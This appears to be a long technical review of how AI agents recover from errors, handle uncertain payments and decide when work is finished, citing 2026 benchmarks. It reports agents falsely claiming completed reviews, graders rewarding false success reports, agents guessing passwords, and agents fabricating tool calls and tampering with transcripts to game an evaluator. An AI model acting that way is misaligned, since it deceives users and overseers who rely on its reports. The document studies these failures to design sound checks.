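Agents recover much less often from errors that leave a lasting change and no visible sign. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 such errors from agents' own runs, for instance enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. They restored each run to the moment just after the error and had up to 12 models continue from there. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, repaired the error and finished the job properly in 16% of its runs. Telling models that an earlier action was wrong, or even which one, made almost no difference to most of them. When GPT-6.1-sol was given a repair plan, its success rate rose to 27%.

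The contrast with ReInBench comes largely from the choice of errors. A click on the wrong field shows up on the next screen, whereas a change to the wrong phone line returns a success message. Dokme and colleagues also kept only errors that still needed repair, 15 of which were impossible to fix, and most models were continuing a run that another model had begun. But even among errors with a known fix, GPT-6.1-sol completed only 54% of the recoveries when it had a plan.

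An agent can complete its task and still leave such damage in place. In AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps, 84 of the continued runs passed the benchmark's own test, but 40 of those left the original error uncorrected. Some of these 40 still had a duplicate payment.

When a change is within the harness's control, the harness can undo it by restoring a saved state, without a repair plan. The harness saves checkpoints of the files and the conversation as the agent works, then returns to an earlier one. It has to restore both together, because if it restored only the files, the agent could start its next attempt believing that a file it had created still exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both and adds a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent does not repeat them.

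In an example from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), an agent had to read a spreadsheet and tried several tools that were not installed. The harness returned it from its sixth checkpoint to the second, where it had first discovered that a tool was missing. The agent kept a note that a command works only if the environment provides it, and that its assumption about the available tools was wrong. It then extracted the data with basic shell commands. The failed attempts had not damaged anything, so the benefit came entirely from abandoning a bad plan and remembering why it had failed.

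Rollback becomes dangerous when the agent has acted on the outside world. If an agent pays an invoice and the harness then restores a checkpoint from before the payment, the agent has no record of paying and may pay again. Wang and colleagues cite a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment after a rollback. The harness can instead take an offsetting action, such as a refund, but that can fail too, and nothing can take back an email that someone has read. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of them, and very few of those mechanisms could undo an outside effect.

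Some errors have to be stopped before they happen. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 runs state by state and found nine errors for which they could establish exactly when repair became impossible. In all nine, the wrong action itself made repair impossible, so even an immediate check after that step would have come too late.

### When a payment may already have gone through

An agent can also cause lasting damage by retrying an action that was correct. Suppose it asks a billing service to charge a customer, and the request times out. The charge may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. The customer may pay twice if the agent retries, or never pay if it gives up.

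*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in six simulated services and recorded every action that took effect. When only the confirmation had been lost, the six strongest models checked the records before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases. Duplicates occurred in 56% of cases when the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice. The agent saw no error when a request was delivered twice, so it had nothing to investigate.

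When the records show no charge, an agent cannot tell from them whether its request was lost or delayed. Suppose the request will take effect in an hour. Until then, the records look the same as if it had been lost, so an agent that would retry a lost request within the hour will also retry this one, and the customer will pay twice. Li proves that any agent that retries lost requests based only on what it can observe risks this double charge, unless it knows the longest time a request can be in transit.

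Waiting works if that time is short and known. With the 90-second delay, a harness that waited two minutes before checking completed the task exactly once in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a harness that waited up to an hour did so in only 84% of cases, and the average task took 50 minutes.

Changing the service to accept idempotency keys works better. An idempotency key is a label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so retrying with the same key is safe. When Li added such keys to every action that needed one, the agents used them in 98% of cases without being told to, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it on the retry. None of the 432 retries of delayed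 requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate.

The harness should therefore create the key once and store it with the planned action. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and content, and a time window. If the harness recomputed such a key for a retry after the window had passed, the key would be different, and the service would treat the retry as a new request.

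### Limits on retries and handing over to a person

Many software libraries automatically retry a timed-out request without notifying the agent. When Li's harness did this up to three times, the share of tasks done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The retry limit should therefore depend mainly on the action. The harness can safely repeat a lookup, or a payment with a stored key, several times. It should not automatically retry a payment that has no key and that it cannot verify.

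The harness has to enforce such limits because an agent caught in a loop cannot reliably decide to stop. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, recommends explicit, mechanical stop rules, such as stopping when the budget is spent, evidence is missing, a check fails or contradictory observations recur.

An agent that stops often escalates, passing the decision to a person or a stronger model. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) treats this as an optimal-stopping problem. At each step the agent either continues and learns more, or stops and hands over, and the best policy is to hand over once the estimated chance of success crosses a threshold. In a one-step version, suppose a person's review costs *h* and always settles the matter, and an undetected error costs *L*. The agent should then escalate when its chance of success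 is below 1 − *h*/*L*. If a review costs $5 and an error costs $200, the threshold is 97.5%. An agent that overestimates its chances will escalate too rarely.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore has the agent escalate if the estimated chance of success is too low and also, however confident the agent is, if the action is irreversible or its cost exceeds a spending limit. The last two conditions matter especially for repeated payments, because Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated an action.

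Escalation worked well in the same experiments when agents used it. One of the services offered no way to look up past actions. When a result there was uncertain, the strongest models called the simulated operator in 87% of cases and duplicated only 13% of the actions, less than half the rate when they could look up past actions and trusted the result. The operator could see what had really happened and took 15 minutes to answer, so a request delayed by 90 seconds had already arrived by then. A real operator would need access to the payment provider's records, the time of the original request and any key sent with it, and might still have to wait before approving a second payment.

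## Deciding whether the work is finished

If no error is detected, a run usually ends when the model stops issuing actions. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveys how 17 agent frameworks determine whether to continue after each turn. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, a run ends once the model writes text of the expected type without calling a tool. Other frameworks, such as smolagents, give the model a tool for submitting its final answer. In both designs, the model's output ends the run. A limit on turns or cost can also end it, but reaching a limit is not evidence that the task is complete.

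The user then receives a closing message, which can look much the same after three different mistakes.

| Mistake | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops too early | A research agent writes a hypothesis and runs no experiment | Comparing the output with the task's requirements |
| The agent wrongly believes the work is correct | A rebuilt plugin passes a small test but hangs in real use | Testing the result independently |
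| The agent reports work it did not do | An agent says it read 240 proofs after opening one | Comparing the report with the trajectory |

The research agent in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) ran on qwen3.7-max and stopped after four turns, or about 65 seconds. In its closing message, it accurately reported that it had completed the first stage and was ready for the next instruction, but the task required it to continue through the experiments by itself. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the output meets the end requirements, so an agent can stop too early without saying anything false.

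*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a plugin that had been hanging at startup. The agent rebuilt it, tested it with a stand-in for the real service, and saw it initialise in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally, but it hung again when the user tried it. The agent had really run the test, but the test did not cover the part that was failing.

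In a benchmark from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 files of proofs, reported that it had read them all in full, and missed all three planted errors. This is an overclaim, a report of work or completion that the agent's own trajectory contradicts. Detecting an overclaim does not require knowing whether the work is correct.

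### How often agents overclaim

Smyth and colleagues published their benchmark, OverclaimBench, in September 2026. It has five review tasks: auditing the security of a billing service, checking an infrastructure configuration, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, vetting mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next few weeks from its backlog. Each involves 100 to 519 files. In the prompts, the researchers asked agents to say how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to lie or hide anything.

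Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs.

A program computed coverage from the output of the agents' tool calls. It counted a file as touched if at least one line found only in that file reached the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents it had started). By this lenient measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the final report and the list of touched files for each incomplete run, and sorted the run into one of three categories.

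| Category | Meaning | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | Some content from every file reached the agent | 366 | |
| Admission | The report discloses that the review was incomplete | 152 | 19.6% |
| Omission | The report leaves the gap undisclosed but does not explicitly claim a full reading | 213 | 27.5% |
| Explicit overclaim | The report claims a full reading that did not happen | 409 | 52.8% |

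Smyth and colleagues call the last two categories misleading, and together these make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The first category required no model judgment. When the researchers had Claude judge every incomplete run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs, so the labels are consistent, though they could still be wrong. Most of the disagreements were between omission and explicit overclaim, so the combined figure is more stable than the figure for either category alone.

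A report can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had compiled them all but opened only 136, and compiling a file does not show the agent its contents. Models also mislead in different ways. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in 9.8% of its incomplete runs and left the gap undisclosed in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 had no omissions but explicitly overclaimed in 59.0% of its incomplete runs. That was still the lowest misleading rate of the twelve models; the highest was 96.2%, for GPT-5.6-luna. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

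Agents that falsely claimed a full review had often missed real problems. Each task contained between one and four planted defects. Agents that explicitly overclaimed missed 58.2% of them, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. Even in that second group, 17.8% of runs had read less than half of the lines. The ratio pools tasks of different difficulty, so it does not measure the effect of overclaiming itself. Agents missed defects mostly because they had not read the evidence. They reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the evidence for them, and 1.8% otherwise. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more defects, 76.8%, partly because many of these runs were on the proof task, where the errors were hardest to spot. But their users knew that the review was incomplete and so had a reason to look again, which an overclaim takes away.

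Using subagents made reviews more complete but did not make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest. In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 and raised the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Among the incomplete reviews, however, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Across all runs, requiring subagents still reduced the share of misleading reports from about 46% to 30%.

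These rates apply to long, tedious reviews. The researchers made the file collections large and interconnected partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### Unfaithful reports in ordinary programming

In a study published in November 2026, Yang and colleagues examined real conversations between developers and coding agents. They began with cases where a developer challenged a claim about the agent's work and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories with eleven subtypes. A claim can belong to more than one.

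| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent passes 225 tests and reports "Done", but it has pushed the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent keeps one line of a code checker's output, which says only that the check ran, and reports "All clean" |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent presents one possible cause of missing sound as the established cause |
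| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent says its fix is part of a proposed change that had been merged an hour before the fix existed |

These shares cover only problems that developers noticed, and they may differ for problems that nobody noticed. The researchers also annotated 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of them. Their definition of an unfaithful claim is broader than overclaiming because it includes sincere conclusions that go beyond the evidence, as with the plugin. After a developer challenged a claim, resolving the problem took a median of three more messages from the developer and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time.

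The same study tested FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the trajectory that preceded it, using the four categories as a guide. On 2,356 claims, it detected 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of its flags were right. The same model, given the same material and simply asked to find unfaithful claims, detected 60%, and 79% of its flags were right. Specifying the comparison can therefore improve detection a lot, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the categories from other differences between the two methods.

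FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2% of faithful claims. Reports contained almost six claims on average, so if the errors were independent, an entirely faithful six-claim report would have about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. Some false alarms occurred because the detector was too strict. In one case, it rejected the claim that an installation had created a file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, even though the installer normally creates it.

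### False success on other kinds of task

Agents can deliver very poor work without overclaiming. In *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to build, extend or improve other agents to meet a written requirement. They could test their work on a few visible cases, and the researchers then graded it on hidden ones. Eleven of the runs that built an agent from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. Yet only nine of the 61 final reports that the researchers checked made a claim that the run's records contradicted. Comparing reports with records would have caught those nine, but the low hidden scores mostly reflect work that nobody had tested against the full requirement.

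In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered an extended agent, that agent, too, reported outcomes that its own logs or state contradicted. One agent meant to update documentation declared its work complete even though four of its five required output categories were empty in every hidden case.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' mistaken beliefs about success more directly. Agents wrote programs to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, with three attempts at each. An agent could end an attempt by stating whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program checked the physical result.

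| System | Failed attempts | Agent said it succeeded | Agent said it failed | No verdict | Success claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 20 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 54 of 57 (95%) |
| Claude Opus 5, researchers' harness | 38 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 36 of 49 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 | 12 | 18 | 30 of 41 (73%) |

The last column gives the pass reliability of the agent's own verdict. GPT-6 Astra's is higher partly because it failed less often and partly because it caught a larger share of its failures. It reported failure in 14 of the 17 failed attempts that ended with a verdict, whereas Claude Opus 5 did so in about half of its own. The attempts without a verdict ran out of tool calls or simulated time, so how the agent would have judged them is unknown.

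Lyu and colleagues call every false claim of success an overclaim. Many of these claims may not meet the definition used here, which requires a claim to contradict the agent's own trajectory. For example, an agent could misjudge an object's position from a camera image and falsely report success without contradicting its trajectory.

### Why agents report success they have not achieved

One possible explanation is lost context, since an agent cannot report its early steps accurately if the harness has discarded them. This is probably not the main cause for the commercial models in OverclaimBench, because even the largest collection of files filled only 76% of the smallest context window. An agent that had opened only one of 240 proofs also had little context to lose. False claims of a full reading were also about equally common whether an agent had read less than a tenth of the material or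 almost all of it. For the open-weight models, Smyth and colleagues cannot rule out an effect of context limits. Missing context is also a more plausible explanation when subagents do the reading, because the main agent may see only their summaries. Smyth and colleagues cite documentation for Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

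Another explanation is that the check is weak. The agent may never compare the files it opened with the files it had to review, or it may check something easier than what it reports checking. In a side experiment on the proof task, the researchers gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form and said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step alone had none. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory.

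A check can also be weak because the agent doesn't act on clear evidence. Chen, Zhao and colleagues call this the evidence-action gap in *Knowing When to Stop* (October 2026). They added obstacles to solvable programming tasks, including some that only a person could remove, such as read-only source code. For each obstacle, they defined in advance what an agent would have to observe to know that it needed help. Across eight model configurations, agents had seen enough in 98.6% of the runs with an obstacle that needed a person, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made 38.9 more tool calls on average, and 34% of the runs continued until they hit a limit, usually of 80 steps. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected in these runs, such as guessing an administrator's password, came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

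*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that in simulated physical tasks, between 65% and 88% of false reports of success, depending on the model, came when the agent had made no measurable progress. If the agents' checks were merely imprecise, one would expect most false reports to come when the task was nearly done.

The remaining explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when a grader scores it highly. If the grader reads a convincing summary without checking the work, it may score a false claim of completion above an honest admission that the work is unfinished. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that the training tasks may be so easy that the model always does the work it reports. Training would then never reward one without the other, and the difference would appear only on longer, more tedious tasks.

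*EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that overlooked a false report. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had generated a training task in which a model must deliver audio clips by an approved route. In two attempts, the model tried to deliver the clips before getting permission, and the tool refused. The model apologised for the error in one attempt, but in the other it told the user that it had delivered the clips. It later completed an approved delivery in both attempts, and both received full reward because the grader checked the final state and ignored the conversation. The training method learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task, so this pair would not have taught the model to be either more or less honest.

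Other evidence shows that training can favour pleasing the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run without safety training (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, July 2026, cited by Smyth and colleagues). They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions followed the grader's preference more. The experiment did not measure false reports of work, but OpenAI has attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In a related case cited by Yang and colleagues, a model trained to simulate tool outputs learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from a judge without making the simulation more accurate.

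The training explanation is therefore plausible, and it fits the finding that more capable models' reports were no more honest. But Smyth and colleagues did not test whether training pressure causes overclaiming. A direct test would train copies of one model with graders that differ only in whether they compare the final report with the trajectory, then measure how often each copy overclaims. The explanations are also compatible, since training does little to teach a model to make a careful final check if it earns the same reward without one.

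### What false reports say about intent

OverclaimBench deliberately leaves intent out of its definition, so it does not show whether agents intend to deceive. An agent can contradict its own trajectory through carelessness, a habit of writing confident summaries, or on purpose.

The errors lean towards claiming success. In the three robot-control systems above, agents claimed success in 27 of 99 failed attempts but reported failure in only 2 of 126 successful ones. All nine contradicted reports in AgentSWE also asserted completion. One would expect this pattern from a deceptive agent, but also from a sincere one that judges its own work too favourably. Stronger evidence of intent would be private reasoning in which the agent acknowledges that it has not read the files, or reports that become more honest when the agent expects someone to check them.

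In an incident this year that came closer to deliberate deception, OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game an evaluation. According to a METR investigation cited by Smyth and colleagues, the agents expected the scorer to inspect their trajectories and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of fabricated tool calls. These agents were already trying to defeat their evaluator, so we can infer little from this case about an agent that skips files in a routine review. But it does mean that a record is weak evidence if the agent can write to it.

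### A procedure for accepting work

**The criteria should be set before the work starts.** They should cover the whole requirement, including parts that no example illustrates. For a document review, they might include a list of every file the agent must read, which a program can later compare with the tool calls. Anthropic's three-agent harness defines "done" before each stage of coding. The best experimental support is indirect. In the sepsis experiment, a safety specification written before the work began increased the share of cases that the team's program caught. AgentSWE shows the danger of relying on visible examples, but good criteria are not enough. In eight of ten runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro extended an existing agent, the delivered version still violated a requirement that feedback during development had identified as violated.

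**Tie each claim to a record made after the last change.** *Loop Engineering* (2026) gives a precise rule. Each record contains a claim, the artefact it concerns, that artefact's version, the verifier, the result and the time. The harness may close a task only if, for every required claim *q*, there is a record *e* such that

*e*.claim = *q*, *e*.version = the current version, and *e*.result = pass.

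In the hotel task, a look at the booking would no longer count once the agent edited it again. The harness should write the records and keep them where the agent cannot change them.

Real cases support the rule. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported its fix was running and healthy in production, when the health check had examined the previous version. However, such errors made up only 3.5% of the claims they classified. Claims went further than their evidence much more often, and a current record can't prevent that. *Loop Engineering* therefore treats a passing test, a successful build and a working service as support for different claims. For the plugin, Yang and colleagues suggest reporting that initialisation with a stand-in took 19 milliseconds and that startup in the real program remains to be checked. They present this as a design proposal and have not tested whether such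 reports lead to better decisions.

A model can have the right records and still describe them incorrectly. In one experiment in Gao's *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026), models delivered 122 verdicts, all correct, but 16 of the responses misreported the facts and another 11 went beyond their authorised scope. A fixed program should therefore compare versions and results wherever it can, and a model should judge only what the program cannot.

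**Something other than the agent that did the work should decide whether it is finished.** *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes that the agent submit a certificate of completion, which a fixed program checks against the task's requirements and a log that cannot be altered. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) adds that the checking program should only read the work. If it repaired a faulty result and then approved it, anyone reading the log could no longer tell checking from repair. In the design in *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), the checking program keeps a record of each rejected attempt, identifies the missing evidence, and escalates after a limited number of retries.

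The main argument for this step is that agents' own declarations are unreliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs by four models, one of which submitted its work in all of its runs but had solved the task in only 44% of them. A gate will still approve wrong work if its check misses the errors, and in the running example it would approve 280 wrong candidates. FaithDetector could be part of a gate, but it checks whether the report matches the trajectory, so it would pass an accurate report of poor work.

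**Accepting "partly done" as an answer** has the most direct experimental support of these steps. In the study of obstacles by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, agents could already end a run by marking their work as unverified. The researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions on when to use it. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the share of runs that reached a limit fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after the agent had enough evidence fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. These results show that agents stopped more sensibly, but the study gives no rate of false completion claims, so it doesn't show whether they also reported more honestly.

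The option also made some agents give up too soon. In ten runs where the fault would have cleared after two failed calls, the agent handed over without changing any code. Nine of these runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Qwen3-Coder-30B, by contrast, used the tool in only 19.7% of the runs where it needed help. In a later test on different tasks, whenever the evidence pointed to an obstacle, the harness reminded this model to review what work was still possible, and its handover rate rose from 16.3% to 42.5%.

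A partial result is useful only if the next person can tell what is left to do. Nearly all the handover messages described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% left out part of what the agent had already changed or verified. The form for a partial result should therefore have separate fields for completed, unfinished and unverified work. Reviewers should also check that the agent doesn't understate what it completed. If the agent updated six of the seven locations that needed a change, withdrawing its whole claim would avoid a falsehood, but someone might then redo those six.

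## Measuring how many errors the checks catch

To measure how many errors an agent's checks catch, researchers need to know whether the work was correct at the moment of each check. The final result of a run is not enough, because an agent may reach a right result by catching and fixing an error or by never making one. When the result is wrong, the check may have missed the error, or the agent may have seen it and failed to repair it. To get this information, researchers can reconstruct real runs or plant errors themselves.

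### Replaying a run to its first candidate

The September 2026 study *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* reconstructs real runs. Ten models worked in the same harness, Terminus-2, on the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench2.1, with three runs per task. The researchers processed each run in five steps:

1. Three language models act as judges. They read the trajectory and identify the tool call that first produced a candidate solution. A plan or a partial draft does not count.
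2. The judges label the result of the agent's own check, up to its first repair. The check either exposed an error, exposed none, or gave no usable result. The agent must have gathered evidence, for instance by running the program. A statement that the work looks correct does not count.
3. A program starts a clean copy of the task environment and executes the recorded commands up to the same tool call. This recreates the candidate.
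4. The benchmark's official tests, which serve as the external evaluator, determine whether the candidate was correct.
5. The researchers compare this with the final result to see whether the agent repaired the errors that its check had exposed.

In one task, the agent had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in the proof language Coq. It filled both gaps in the file, which gave it a candidate that the replay showed to be wrong. When the agent compiled the proof, the compiler rejected a line that applied an equation in the wrong direction. The agent corrected the line, compiled again without errors and stopped. The final proof was right, so the run counts as one detected and repaired error.

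### What the ten agents caught

| Measure | Average | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidates that were right | 31.93% | 12.02% | 49.24% |
| Candidates that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98.05% | 100% |
| Wrong candidates flagged (detection rate) | 61.43% | 48.92% | 71.53% |
| Right candidates passed | 90.25% | 86.75% | 93.11% |
| Flagged candidates that were wrong | 92.65% | 85.48% | 98.69% |
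| Passed candidates that were right (pass reliability) | 51.52% | 29.75% | 67.32% |
| Detected errors repaired (repair rate) | 49.36% | 23.65% | 75.68% |
| Final results that were right | 57.34% | 26.60% | 78.65% |

The running example uses rounded versions of these averages. An alarm was usually justified, but a pass was right only about half the time.

The agents checked almost everything even though the harness's prompt never told them to. However, just listing a file to confirm it existed counted as a check, so the figure can be this high even though GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files in the earlier study of software repairs.

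The detection rate includes errors that the agent overlooked, because the judges counted an error as exposed if the check's output showed it. Some failed repairs may therefore be errors that the agent never tried to fix.

However, the rate covers only the first round of checking. Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first candidate and the final result. Errors that the first check caught and the agent then repaired account for about 18.5 of those points, calculated by multiplying each agent's share of wrong candidates by its detection and repair rates. The other roughly seven points must come mostly from errors that the first check missed and the agent fixed later.

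### What the correlation of 0.98 means

Agents with higher repair rates had more correct final results, with a correlation of 0.98 across the ten models. The researchers take this as a sign of how much recovery matters, but it does not prove that better repair caused the better results.

Part of the link between repair and final accuracy is built in, because every repaired run counts as a correct final result. A stronger model is also likely to be better at every part of the task. Calculating from the study's per-model figures gives the same correlation of 0.98 between the share of first candidates that were right and final accuracy. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of good repair from that of good first attempts.

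In the same figures, detection rate and final accuracy have a correlation of −0.92, so agents that catch a smaller share of their errors tend to be more accurate. Strong agents may fix the obvious errors before they have a complete candidate, which leaves mostly subtle ones for the check. This is a more plausible explanation than the idea that catching fewer errors improves accuracy.

To establish the effect of repair, an experiment would have to change only an agent's repair ability. The study's training method doesn't do this, because it also improved the first candidates.

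### The same check with a better agent

Writing the earlier formula for pass reliability in terms of odds separates the agent's contribution from the check's. With *p* for the share of candidates that are right, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate,

odds that a passed candidate is right = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*)].

The check determines only the second factor, which is 0.9 / 0.4 in the running example. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by 2.25, regardless of which agent produced it. If the agent gets 800 of 1,000 candidates right instead of 300, only the first factor changes, but the share of candidates passing the same check that are right rises from 49% to 90%.

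| Candidates right before the check | Passes that are right | Flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 98% |
| 30% | 49% | 93% |
| 50% | 69% | 86% |
| 80% | 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 98% | 24% |

The last column moves the other way, so a high share of justified alarms may only mean that the agent makes many mistakes.

Two of the ten agents show the effect. Qwen3.5-9B's checks flagged 70% of its wrong candidates, and GPT-5.5's flagged 50%. Both passed about 92% of the right ones. Yet only 30% of the candidates that Qwen3.5-9B passed were right, compared with 64% for GPT-5.5, because 12% of Qwen3.5-9B's first candidates were right, compared with 49% of GPT-5.5's. If the two models kept their checks but swapped starting accuracies, the formula gives the share of passed candidates that would be right as about 75% for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for GPT-5.5.

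A builder who reads that a check has a pass reliability of 90% therefore needs to know how often the agent was right before the check. Pass reliability can also be much lower when the same agent works on harder tasks. Detection and false-alarm rates vary less across agents and tasks, but they still vary, since a better agent makes different errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies in which automatic checks supply the reward for training, reports that a checker's errors change as the model improves and recommends measuring the checker on that model's own outputs.

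### Where the replay figures are uncertain

The labels come from three model judges. On 20 trajectories that people had reviewed, the judges' accuracy ranged from 77% to 87% on whether a candidate existed, whether the agent checked it and what the check showed. A majority vote probably removed some mistakes. But all three judges agreed on the candidate's exact position in only 74% of runs, and the accuracy figures do not cover position. If the judges place a candidate too early, unfinished work counts as a wrong candidate, and the agent's next planned step can look like a repair.

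Labelling mistakes affect the false-alarm rate most. If the judges mislabel one check result in ten at random, a check that catches 62.5% of errors and never raises a false alarm will appear to catch 60% of errors and flag 10% of correct candidates, the same figures as in the running example.

The agent's account of events can also mislead model annotators. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic used to review the cybersecurity incidents discussed earlier. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the tool calls and their results. The judges in the terminal study could also read the agent's written analysis, although they were told to classify only the actual output.

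Replay worked in 98% of the runs where the researchers tried it, so the missing runs can hardly change the averages. It worked well because a program could rebuild the task environment from scratch. Replay would be much harder for an agent that uses live websites, whose contents change, and dangerous for one that makes payments, because it would repeat them. The method also leaves out runs that never produced a candidate, which were 4% of all runs but 15% of those by Qwen3.6-27B.

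All ten models ran in one harness, Terminus-2, which prompts them for an analysis and a plan before the commands at every turn. This may encourage checking. Another harness could produce different rates, especially if it hides tool output or ends the run at the first complete answer.

The official tests can be wrong too. An audit in *Veritas* (2026) found that 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later version of the benchmark, accepted a defective output. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the tests for 36 of 106 tasks still gave full marks after one block of changes was removed from the correct solution. People may find more of these gaps than models do. When OpenAI reviewed the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, "low-coverage tests" was the problem human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, while an automated pipeline chose it for 4.1%. When a test accepts a wrong output,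 an agent that misses the error appears correct, and an agent that catches it appears to have raised a false alarm.

### Planting known errors

Much of the work that agents do has no official test. To measure how well a checker finds errors in research papers, for example, researchers can insert errors and count how many it catches. *FLAWS* (2025) contains 713 pairs, each made up of a peer-reviewed paper and an error that undermines one of the paper's main claims. Language models inserted the errors.

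Detection rates on such tests have risen very quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduced the CRED benchmark for economics papers that estimate the effect of a policy. Its Classification of Research Errors and Defects lists the types of error a checker should find. In early 2025, the first reasoning models caught around 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models caught about five in six, and in July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol caught 99%.

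The 99% detection rate applies to papers with one planted error each. Detection fell when a paper contained several, and the models' confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to indicate which papers a person could safely leave unread. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured how many reported errors were real only for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no false-alarm figure to match the 99%.

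Papers written by agents may normally contain several errors. The same researchers ran an automated checker on 1,000 AI-written economics papers. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842, according to an article in *The Economist* quoted by Cowen (2026) in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. Some of those findings may be false alarms, but a detection rate measured on papers with a single error is a poor guide to how well a checker does on papers like these.

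Scores depend largely on how hard the planted errors are to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so obvious that the models found practically everything. For the final set, Litvak also deleted text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. The best system, GPT-5.5, then caught 71 errors, and the worst of the 11 caught 30. All systems together caught 93, while running the same model three times caught no additional errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions. An agent that skips part of a task also leaves something out, so a test that only alters numbers and sentences would give little evidence of whether a check catches that kind of mistake.

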